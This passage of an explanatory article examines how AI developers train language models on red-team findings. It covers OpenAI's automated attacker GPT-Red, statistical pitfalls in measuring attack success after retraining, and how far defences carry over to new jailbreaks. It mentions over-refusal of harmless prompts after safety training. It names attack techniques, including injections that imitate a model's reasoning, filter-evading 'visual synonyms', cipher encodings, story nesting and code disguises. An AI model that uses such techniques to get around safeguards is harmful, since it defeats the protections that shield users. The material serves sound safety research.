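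*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) treats safety training as a game between two separate models. This also gives the developer a trained attacker model for testing other models. The paper recommends keeping the attacker model in controlled settings because it would be just as useful to a real attacker.

But training an attacker and defender together doesn't guarantee varied attacks. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker on single messages, then on longer conversations, and then alternated between updating the attacker and the defender. The defenders were competitive on safety and kept their general abilities. However, the attacks still tended to become more alike during training, which the researchers link to GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used.

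OpenAI trained GPT-Red, the attacker it built to train GPT-5.6, against many defenders because in early experiments with only one, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine different models, it learned to look for each model's weaknesses, and an attack that worked on one model often failed on the others.

Each round of GPT-Red's training starts with a defender model doing an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results. An attacker model receives a goal and one place where it may insert text, perhaps a single search result. It tests drafts on the defender and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject the attack if it breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real attacker could not reach. Otherwise the defender continues its task with the malicious text in place. The attacker earns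 a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so the defender can't do well by refusing everything. OpenAI then updates both models and repeats the process.

This took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on a set of scenarios that people had attacked in a public competition. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the people. Some of this advantage came from being able to test attacks on the target first. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the people with a single attempt and did considerably better when it could practise. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

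OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. The researchers ranked a collection of attacks by how often they had succeeded, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. They also held back one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and all tasks in which an agent writes software. On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and 89% in the best case.

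The improvement was larger on direct prompt injections, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. One kind of attack uses text that imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's plan as its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6 failed on 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct injections. But GPT-Red had also supplied the training attacks, so these results measure resistance to an attacker whose style was already in the model's training data.

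The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with its next major model, reports that the company trained the model with further attacks of this kind and checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds had not started working again. In OpenAI's own test, the share of indirect injections that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The company has retired some older tests because recent models pass them almost every time.

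In a test with the security company Gray Swan, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker who can try repeatedly still has a realistic chance of success. OpenAI's own figure counts single attempts, so it is not directly comparable with these results.

### Findings from outside experts

Automated attackers produce most of the attacks, but OpenAI also hires outside experts, such as scientists and lawyers, to attack its models. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company handles these experts' findings. The experts record each conversation, usually with a risk rating and the reasons for it. OpenAI's staff then decide whether the model's reply breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they must decide whether to write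 one or to change how the model should behave.

Ahmad and colleagues say little about training on these findings, only that testing an early version of a model may inform later post-training. They don't report how many of the experts' conversations OpenAI trains on, and the number may well be small. Wallace and colleagues argue that human red teaming produces valuable examples but can't supply the quantity and variety that training needs. They used attacks from the human competition to test GPT-5.6.

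Other findings lead to changes in the safeguards around a model. Red teamers testing OpenAI's image generator DALL-E got past its defences against sexual images by using "visual synonyms", and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Testers of GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. OpenAI used the testers' recordings to develop protections and a test that detects when the model departs from its assigned voice. Before launching its ChatGPT agent, OpenAI fixed 16 critical vulnerabilities that red teamers had found in it, according to VentureBeat.

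Findings from automated attacks can also improve filters, which developers can update without retraining the main model. Automated red teaming for GPT-5.6 found universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests, and OpenAI extended its safeguards to cover more of them. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for these jailbreaks, equivalent to a single chip running for about 80 years, and planned to continue the search after release.

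Ahmad and colleagues give the most detail about turning findings into repeatable tests. For DALL-E 3, experts found gaps involving misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI gave some of their prompts to GPT-4, which wrote many more in the same style. DALL-E 3 receives its requests through a language model, so a classifier based on GPT-4 checked whether that language model refused or safely rewrote each prompt. This turned a few experts' work into a test that OpenAI could run on later versions with little effort. OpenAI took a similar approach when preparing its o1 models.

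One finding can serve several of these purposes. Ahmad and colleagues don't describe a rule for keeping test prompts separate from training prompts.

### The case for training on what red teams find

The main argument for training on attack findings is that a developer who knows about a failure should fix it before other people find it. Google's researchers could make a working injection for under $10, and an attacker could send the same email to any number of users. A company that knew this and released the agent unchanged would struggle to justify its decision to a customer whose passport number was stolen.

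Developers can also fix such a failure without training, by adding a filter or a warning or by removing the risky feature. But new attacks can get past a filter, and Shi and colleagues argue that filters leave the underlying problem in place, which is that the model confuses material it should read with instructions it should follow. In their calendar results, the warning and the training worked better together than either did alone, which favours combining defences.

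Training can also make a model less useful, as Phi-3's refusals of harmless prompts suggest. More recent results are encouraging. Gemini 2.5 scored about as well as other leading models in a public ranking based on people's preferences, and Wallace and colleagues found no loss of general ability or increase in unnecessary refusals in GPT-5.6. The developers made these comparisons themselves, but they have a strong commercial reason to notice if their models become less helpful.

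Developers train on attack findings to make attacks harder and more expensive, but they don't expect to remove every failure. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it. Even a partial fix is worthwhile, because many attackers will give up or never find a method that works.

Developers sometimes keep known attacks out of training. OpenAI held out the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, and some of them still worked on the finished GPT-5.6. Training on those attacks too would probably have fixed more of the model's weaknesses, but OpenAI could then no longer have used them as a held-out set.

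## Why does training on a finding spoil it as a measurement?

A red team's attack success rate can be accurate for the checkpoint the team tested. But if the developer trains on the successful attacks and then runs them again, the new rate is weak evidence of how often other attacks will succeed. This is true for three separate reasons, and a developer who addresses one can still be misled by the others.

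The most obvious reason is that the model has learned the test items, such as the stage-play request for a doctor's note. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), which studies language models that write programs to score well on a benchmark, compares this to a problem in computerised exams, where testing organisations limit how often each question appears. Once the tested system has adapted to an item, the item "stops measuring the construct", meaning the ability the test was supposed to reveal.

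Findings are also a biased sample of attacks, because the red team kept only those that worked. This would distort a retest even if nobody trained on them, because an attack that works once may fail the next time. If a red team tries 1,000 attacks, each with a 30% chance of working on any given try, about 300 will work and be saved. If the team runs those 300 again on the same model, only about 90 will work. A developer who retrained the model between the two runs might credit the training with a 70% reduction that would have happened anyway.

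Finally, the old test never sampled the retrained model's behaviour. Training changes weights that the model uses for all its replies, so it can affect how the model responds to attacks unlike those in the training data. Some of these attacks may stop working, as the developer hopes, and others may start working. The red team also designed its attacks around the old model's weaknesses, and would have searched elsewhere if it had been testing the new one.

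### A worked example

This invented example shows how large the error can be. Here, a failure mode means a group of attacks that a single fix would stop entirely. A model has ten common failure modes, each containing 0.5% of attacks, and 500 rare ones, each containing 0.01%. No attack belongs to more than one mode, and every attack in a mode succeeds. The common modes account for 5% of attacks and the rare ones for another 5%, so the attack success rate is 10%.

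A red team makes 1,000 attempts, drawn at random from the attacks that people would really use. The developer then fixes every mode that the team found. The chance that all 1,000 attempts miss a mode with share *p* is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is 0.7% for a common mode and 90.5% for a rare one. On average, the results are:

| | Common modes | Rare modes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of modes | 10 | 500 | 510 |
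| Success rate before the fixes | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Modes found and fixed | 9.9 | 47.6 | 57.5 |
| Success rate after the fixes | 0.03% | 4.52% | 4.56% |

The developer now replays the 100 or so attacks that succeeded, and none works. Replaying all 1,000 attempts also gives a success rate of 0%, because the other 900 never worked. But about 4.6% of fresh attacks still succeed, so someone trying attacks at random would need about 22 attempts on average to succeed.

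The fixes removed more than half of the successful attacks because the red team had found nearly all the common modes. Further rounds would achieve much less. Another 1,000 random attempts on the repaired model, followed by more fixes, would lower the attack success rate only from 4.6% to 4.1%. Getting it to 1% would take about 16,000 attempts in total, even though the replay score would be 0% after every round.

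Training on a random half of the successful attacks and testing on the other half does not avoid the problem. The model has not learned the test items, but the red team still selected them for success. In the example, about 52% of them would still work on the repaired model, whereas the success rate for fresh attacks would be 5.2%. The 52% is the share of the old model's failures that survived the repair. To convert it into a success rate for attacks in general, the developer has to multiply it by the original success rate of 10%, which is known only if the red team counted its failed attempts. Even then, the result leaves out any attack that failed on the old model but works on the new one.

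### Estimating what the red team missed

The red team's log contains enough information to estimate the 4.6% without any new attacks. The Good–Turing estimate is

remaining success rate ≈ (modes seen exactly once) / (number of attempts).

In the example, the team would see about 45.6 modes exactly once, nearly all of them rare. Dividing by 1,000 gives 4.56%.

This works because each attempt in the log can be treated as a new one and compared with the other 999. It hit a mode that the others missed only if that mode appears exactly once in the full log, so the share of attempts that did this estimates the chance that one more attempt would find a new mode. The probability of seeing a mode with share *p* exactly once in *n* attempts is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all modes and dividing by *n* gives the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the average share of attacks that hit modes missed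 by *n* − 1 attempts. The estimate is therefore correct on average, except that it applies to a log of *n* − 1 attempts rather than *n*.

Any one red team could be lucky or unlucky, so with these numbers the estimate would typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points. That is roughly the error the developer would get from running 1,000 fresh attacks on the repaired model.

According to the statistician I. J. Good, Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War. Ecologists use it to estimate how much of a forest's wildlife their samples have missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each path an input can take through the program's code counts as a species.

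Böhme's main example is a week-long test of a widely used image-processing library. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, with 124.8 million inputs and 95 such paths, the estimate was about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer found no crashes all week. Since an undiscovered crash must lie on an undiscovered path, and most new paths are harmless, Böhme treats the estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability.

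A fuzzer can recognise a new path even when nothing goes wrong, so it can estimate the remaining risk before it finds any failures. But a red team testing a language model usually records only whether each attack succeeded. If none did, the team has no failure modes to count, and the formula gives a remaining risk of zero, however few attacks the team tried.

### When the estimate is wrong

The estimate depends on the assumptions that each fix stops every attack in its mode and no other attacks, that retraining creates no new failures, and that attackers keep choosing attacks as they did before.

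None of these is likely to hold exactly. If each fix stopped only 80% of the attacks in its mode, the success rate in the example would be 5.6% instead of 4.6%. If the fixes generalised enough to close half of the undiscovered rare modes too, it would be 2.3%. If retraining opened a new mode hit by 1% of attacks, the rate would again be about 5.6%. Replaying the old successes would not reveal the new mode, but replaying the 900 failed attempts would, because about nine of them would now succeed.

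Attackers who adapt can make the estimate far less accurate. The 4.6% is an average over people who choose attacks at random, but someone who finds one open mode can keep using it and succeed every time.

The estimate also depends on what the red team counts as a single mode. Böhme's fuzzer identifies paths automatically, but people have to decide whether a forged doctor's note and a forged reference letter are the same failure. If they treat all 100 successes as different, the estimate is 10%, as if training had fixed only those exact prompts. If they sort the successes into five broad kinds of harm, each kind will almost certainly appear more than once, and the estimate is zero. Successes belong in the same group if one fix stops them all, which the developer can find out only by testing the retrained model.

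Böhme points out that the estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same limit in terms of attackers, with a guarantee that covers only those whose resources and tools are no better than the assessor's. Anthropic's crowdworkers never produced the role-play attack that its own staff knew about, so no calculation from the crowdworkers' log could have accounted for it.

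Real testers also learn from what they find. Many modern fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and generate variations of them, which makes nearby discoveries more likely. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the true risk for these fuzzers. An engineer who relied on those estimators to decide when to stop might have needed to test for orders of magnitude longer. The paper calls this effect adaptive bias and proposes estimators that correct for it.

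Human red teams adapt in similar ways, by giving up on dead ends and trying variations of whatever succeeded. The calculation also fails if the team repeats each successful attack once to make sure it was not a fluke and logs both attempts, because then no mode appears exactly once and the estimate falls to zero.

The estimate can also be too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a hypothetical program in which the hundredth test run enters an unexplored region and reaches more than 1,000 new pieces of code. The number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The paper's solution is to count the test runs that contain something seen only once. There are three of these, so the estimate is 3%. In tests on eight real programs, this reduced the median error to a fifth of its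 previous size. A red team should likewise count conversations rather than kinds of harmful reply, because a single conversation can contain several kinds.

### Using the same held-out set repeatedly

Developers rarely use a held-out set only once. They test a version, change the training, test again, and keep the version with the best result. Each choice makes the final model depend a little more on the held-out attacks, even though it was never trained on them.

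Say a developer trains 20 versions of a model and tests each on the same 400 held-out attacks. Each version's true attack success rate is 5%, so on average 20 attacks should work. Some versions will do better by luck. If the versions fail independently, the best of the 20 will typically let through only about 12 attacks, and the developer will report a rate of 3% for a model whose true rate is 5%. Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same attacks, so the underestimate would usually be smaller in practice.

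Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated a more extreme case in *The reusable holdout*. They generated 10,000 data points, each with 10,000 variables and a random label, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst picked the variables that correlated best with the label in this training data, then kept only those whose correlations were also large enough, and had the same sign, in a holdout set of another 10,000 points. The analyst combined the remaining variables into a single predictor. With 500 variables, the predictor appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both the training data and the holdout, but it did no better than chance on fresh data.

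Many tiny errors can add up to one this large. Among 10,000 data points, a meaningless variable can easily have a correlation of 0.015 with the label. If 500 independent variables each have a correlation of that size in the chosen direction, their combined vote is right about 63% of the time on those points. The analyst used the holdout only to decide which variables to keep, but that was enough to fit the predictor to the holdout.

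Dwork and colleagues also offered a remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls the analyst's access to the holdout. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a predictor is. If the training data and the holdout give nearly the same answer, the algorithm returns the training data's answer, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout. If the answers differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout's answer with random noise added. This use of noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group while revealing very little about any individual. The algorithm can keep giving valid answers until the number of questions on which the two sets disagree is roughly the square of the number of data points in the holdout.

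Thresholdout would be hard to use for red teaming. In the experiment, its answers could be wrong by up to four percentage points, which is too coarse to tell a success rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. A larger holdout would allow more precise answers. More seriously, the method works by hiding the individual test items, and a developer who learns that some attacks still succeed will want to read them and fix the problem. The guarantee also assumes that the holdout and future data come from the same distribution, which is untrue if attackers change their methods.

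Hardt (2015), one of the paper's authors, warned in a blog post of the same title that a company's internal benchmark could become unreliable through repeated use. In practice, reuse has often done less harm than is theoretically possible. When researchers checked two image-recognition benchmarks by testing models on newly collected images, accuracy fell by 3–15% for CIFAR-10 and 11–14% for ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images.

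*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) helps explain why. In the study, AI agents developed models for eight datasets while repeatedly checking their progress on a validation set. Agents that learned only whether each new model beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw full numerical scores. A fresh agent could largely reproduce the results from a description of at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is too short to carry much information about particular test items. But agents that could read the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs reliably overfitted. At 38 of 102 points where an agent improved its best score, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data.

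Training on findings is much closer to the last case, because the developer reads the attacks and trains on them, and the attacks contain far more information than a score. The reassuring results apply to a developer who keeps the test attacks hidden and looks only at the success rate.

Even scores can reveal too much if there are many. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied benchmarks that report several results for each model, as a safety test does when it gives separate figures for different kinds of harm. A benchmark with a few fixed criteria needs a test set that grows with the logarithm of the number of models submitted. Once the number of criteria is about as large as that logarithm, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of models. For 10,000 models, the logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100.

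Allouah and Duchi then exploited four language-model benchmarks by submitting many random combinations of existing models and learning from the results. When the benchmark revealed an overall score only if it was a new best, their final entry ranked first on the reused test questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. The figure rose to 95% when the benchmark also revealed results for each task. They leave open how often this happens when developers are not trying to exploit a benchmark.

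### Comparing success rates before and after training

A developer who reports that training reduced the attack success rate is comparing the old checkpoint with the new one. Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions for such a comparison to be meaningful. Each rate estimates a probability of success under some threat model, and the first condition, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the two probabilities are worth comparing. The second is that each observed rate is a valid measurement of its probability.

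Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which conceptual coherence fails. In a published comparison, one jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each harmful request, used a model to select the most promising one, and counted a success if that response was harmful. For the second, they generated only one response per request. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model with no jailbreak. With 50 tries each and a setting that made replies more random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model scored 88%, under a slightly different judging system.

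The before and after figures from replayed attacks also measure different things. In the worked example, the 10% estimates how often a random attack succeeds against the old model. The 0% estimates how often an attack succeeds against the new model if it succeeded against the old one and the developer then fixed that failure. The 0% therefore applies only to attackers who copy old jailbreaks.

Replaying also changes the conditions of the attack. Under Chouldechova and colleagues' definition, a threat model should state whether attackers develop their attacks on the target or on another model. The red team developed its attacks on the old checkpoint, so replaying them tests the new checkpoint with attacks made for a different model. For a coherent comparison, both checkpoints should face attackers with the same goals, skills, time and number of tries. The attackers should be free to look for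 new weaknesses in each checkpoint, so their prompts will probably change.

A coherent comparison can still lack measurement validity if the prompts are poor. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the earlier study's 160 requests and found that many were not harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten requests in the political activities category clearly broke OpenAI's policy. If a developer trained a model to stop refusing harmless questions like these, the model would be better, but its attack success rate on this test would rise.

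The overall failure rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of replies that passed or failed. They suggest calling this share an observed frequency and weighting it by how often people make each kind of request. In one test, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful ones. After weighting by how common each kind of request is in real conversations, hateful content was about six times as frequent as self-harm content. A training run that improved one category and worsened the other could therefore raise or lower the overall rate, depending on the weights.

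The judge is another source of error. Let α be the true success rate, *t* the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless replies that it wrongly marks as harmful. On average, the observed rate is

observed rate = *t*α + *f*(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues show that two models with the same true rate of 50% can get observed rates of 46% and 60%, even though the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. The rates differ because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two models. They cite a real case in which two judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely as harmful.

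Safety training is especially likely to change a judge's error rates, because it changes how a model writes. Suppose 10% of attacks succeed, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The observed success rate is 10.8%. If training then teaches the model to put a warning before its harmful replies, and the judge catches only 60% of these, the observed rate falls to 7.8%, although the model gives harmful replies as often as before. The risk is greater if the judge also supplied the reward during training, as Anthropic's preference model did in 2022.

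The judge's false alarms matter more as a model improves. If the true attack success rate falls to 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the observed rate will be about 1.1%, and most of the recorded successes will be false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model. For a before-and-after comparison, people would need to check a sample of replies from both checkpoints.

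### Red teaming without measurement

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt some red teaming from these conditions because it serves only as what they call an "existence proof". It shows that a model can fail in a certain way, perhaps one that nobody had thought of, without estimating how often. One forged doctor's note proves that a checkpoint will forge documents under some circumstances. The red team doesn't need a random sample or a success rate to show this, and it can look wherever it expects to find failures.

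This proof still holds for the old checkpoint after training on the note. If a red teamer gets the new checkpoint to forge a note under another pretext, that one success is enough to show that the repair was incomplete.

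## How much of the improvement survives new attackers and new prompts?

When the attack success rate falls after training, the developer has fixed something, but the fix may not extend far beyond the attacks in the training data. Researchers check this by comparing the trained model's results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks. Google's researchers found that, after training, old injections worked on 18% of tries and the best new ones on 42%. How much of an improvement survives depends heavily on how unfamiliar the new attacks are. Some testers change a few words of a known trick, and others pay skilled people to study the defence and break it.

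### Public prompts and newly written ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guardrails, which are models that read each request and decide whether the main model should answer it. Of the 1,445 test prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets, including collections of jailbreaks that people had used in 2022 and 2023. Young created the other 145 for the study. A guardrail was correct if it blocked a harmful prompt or allowed a harmless one.

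All nine guardrails in this comparison did worse on the new prompts than on the public ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

For some guardrails these figures are misleading, because the two sets have different mixtures of prompts. Young's counts imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that allowed everything would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set without having memorised anything. Young also reports each guardrail's accuracy on harmful prompts across both sets, which is enough to estimate how many it caught in each:

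| Guardrail | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

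The ranges in the last two columns cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts. LlamaGuard's drop of 26 percentage points disappears when only harmful prompts are counted, because it caught about a fifth of them in both sets. The smaller Granite model caught about half of the harmful prompts in each set. But the three guardrails that did best on public attacks still did much worse on the new ones. Qwen3Guard caught nine in ten of the harmful public prompts but about a third of the 135 harmful new ones, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

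Young suspects that some guardrails had seen the public prompts during training, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts also differ in style. One public prompt is an open request for a script that hijacks people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, the writer claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the vendor database. The second might be harder for a guardrail to recognise even if it had seen neither. The new prompts also may not all deserve to be blocked. One is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access), and many people who ask that want to protect themselves.

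A cleaner test of familiarity would use new prompts written in the same blunt style as the public ones. The results still matter to anyone choosing a guardrail from published scores, because Qwen3Guard ranked first of nine on the public prompts but fifth on the new ones.

### Public attacks as training data

Young withheld the detailed templates for the new prompts to prevent misuse, which also makes it harder for developers to train on them. Most researchers publish their attack datasets, which other people then use for their own purposes.

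Some datasets were meant for both training and assessment from the start. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, with results for 18 attack methods and 33 models. It also proposed a way to use automated attacks in safety training, and reported the best robustness at the time against GCG, an attack that appends a computer-generated string of text to a harmful request. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends HarmBench as especially valuable for repeated rounds of safety training, but a developer who uses it this way will need a different test afterwards.

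Ten of the 22 people whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had reused existing datasets in their red-teaming research, mainly to build new attacks and to train and evaluate models. One interviewee chose a dataset that earlier papers had used so that comparisons with those papers would be fair. This is sensible for any one researcher, but if everyone does it, the field trains and tests on the same few datasets.

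Reused data also carries over earlier judgements about harm. One interviewee scored chatbots' replies with a classifier based on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which Facebook's crowdworkers produced in 2020, and so inherited the dataset's definition of offensive language. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because they didn't match his understanding of a copyright violation.

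These datasets are also less varied than their size suggests. An interviewee who had used BeaverTails, a collection of about 30,000 questions and answers, found that most of its harmful actions were rewordings of one another. Another interviewee noticed the same problem in AdvBench, a widely used set of about 500 harmful requests. If a researcher splits such a dataset at random into training and test halves, a request for a forged doctor's note can appear in one half and a slight rewording of it in the other, so the model is tested on requests much like those it was trained on.

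Researchers often check whether test prompts are exact duplicates of training prompts, but this misses overlap in topic. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training models to resist jailbreaks and checked their training data against its tests. It found that one training dataset "overlaps in topic but not in exact prompt" with the attack benchmarks. Good results on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about topics that the training data left out. The overlap isn't necessarily a flaw, since real attackers will also ask about familiar topics.

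*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) tests a method on prompts from HarmBench and WildJailbreak, a dataset whose makers proposed it for both safety training and testing. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged. For each prompt, it adjusts the numbers that represent the words inside the model until OpenAI's moderation tool gives the reply a low harm score. With a version of Llama 3.1, the number of harmful WildJailbreak prompts that led to a flagged reply fell from 218 of 2,000 to zero. But the same moderation tool guided the adjustments and flagged the replies, so the result mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The same problem arose when Anthropic's preference model scored chatbots that had been trained on its scores.

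AdaSteer, a rival method in the same experiment, gives a better idea of how well a defence transfers between datasets. It steers a model's internal activity in directions learned from examples, which Saglam and Kalogerias took from WildJailbreak's training portion. AdaSteer reduced the number of flagged prompts from 218 to 85 on WildJailbreak's test portion, but the number rose from 17 to 22 on HarmBench's 400 direct requests. A rise of five could easily be chance, but the improvement clearly did not carry over. The source of the examples may not fully explain this, because a method that simply adds random noise also did worse on HarmBench than no defence.

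### The same kinds of request, attacked in different ways

Chua and colleagues tested whether refusal training protects a model against four published attacks. PAIR has one language model keep rewriting a harmful request until it works. PAP rewrites requests to make them more persuasive, DeepInception places them in stories within stories, and CodeAttack disguises them as programming tasks. The researchers checked that their training set contained no prompts from the four attack sets, then trained models on a mix of ordinary conversations and harmful requests paired with refusals. They then ran each attack on 100 harmful requests.

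A judge model rated each reply from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. The numbers below are therefore average scores, and they don't give the share of attacks that worked. They are for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

| Attack method | Before training | After refusal training | After HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
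| PAP | 0.655 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| DeepInception | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.290 |

Plain refusal training carried over very well to three of the attacks, but replies to CodeAttack became more harmful. The same happened with a Qwen model, whose CodeAttack score rose from 0.417 to 0.505. A developer who tested only the first three attacks would have reported a large improvement and missed that CodeAttack had become more effective.

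Part of the improvement came from refusing more prompts of every kind. The Llama model's refusal rate on a set of harmless prompts rose from 10.9% to 23.9%. HARC, the researchers' own method, lowered it to 3.5%.

Chua and colleagues explain the CodeAttack result by examining the models' internal activity. They found one pattern associated with recognising harm and another with refusing. HARC trains a model to produce both patterns together, which helps when the model recognises a request as harmful but answers anyway. When CodeAttack disguised a request as code, the model's activity closely resembled its activity for a harmless request, so HARC had little recognition of harm to link to refusal.

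A second stage of training, on the dataset whose topics overlapped with the tests, lowered the Llama model's CodeAttack score from 0.290 to 0.060. The same stage also lowered Qwen's CodeAttack score, but it raised Qwen's PAIR score from 0.140 to 0.350. So how well training carries over can depend on the model as well as the attack. The researchers ran most of these comparisons only once, so small differences between methods mean little.

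### Variants of a known attack

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) provides the most encouraging evidence that findings can help protect against attacks other than the ones found. The researchers assumed that no defence would stop every jailbreak, so a developer should watch for new ones and react quickly. They measured how much protection a developer could get from a single example.

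The researchers chose six jailbreak strategies, such as encoding a request in a cipher or leading a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic. For each strategy, they gave a language model a successful example and had it write about 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They trained a guardrail on the imitations and harmless prompts, and placed it in front of three chatbots. They tested it on new attacks that used the same strategies, and on variants of those strategies that were absent from its training data. For example, the training attacks used a Caesar cipher or numeric character codes, and the variant used Morse code. Another variant hid the harmful request in a paragraph to be completed, instead of in a table or a computer script.

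Updating the guardrail with one example of each strategy cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the familiar strategies and by 93.6% for the variants, averaged over the chatbots. Most of the protection therefore carried over to the variants. If 1,000 attacks of each kind had worked before the update, about 4 familiar ones and 64 variants would still work. The guardrail blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before, so it wasn't stopping attacks by blocking everything.

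How a developer uses a finding also affects how far the protection extends. Peng and colleagues had a language model write text-matching rules from the same examples. With one example per strategy, the rules cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants than the trained guardrail did. Generating more imitations of each attack helped the guardrail a great deal, which supports the developers' practice of expanding a few findings into large training sets.

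The updated guardrail will probably protect less in practice, for two reasons. The researchers trained and tested on different harmful requests, but they took all of them from AdvBench, where many requests are near-duplicates, so the experiment tests new disguises better than new topics. They also designed the variants in advance, whereas real attackers can see which attempts the guardrail blocks and change them until one gets through.

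### How long an attacker needs

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) timed people as they made new attacks on the retrained system. The researchers, at the non-profit Redwood Research, wanted a language model that continued short stories without ever describing an injury to a character. They chose this task because ordinary people could easily recognise a failure. A classifier rejected any proposed sentence that seemed to describe an injury, and contractors looked for injuries it would miss.

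The researchers attacked and retrained the classifier in three rounds. Contractors wrote the first round of attacks by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased those attacks for the second. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed an ordinary example for every attack they added, so every version of the classifier trained on 166,210 examples.

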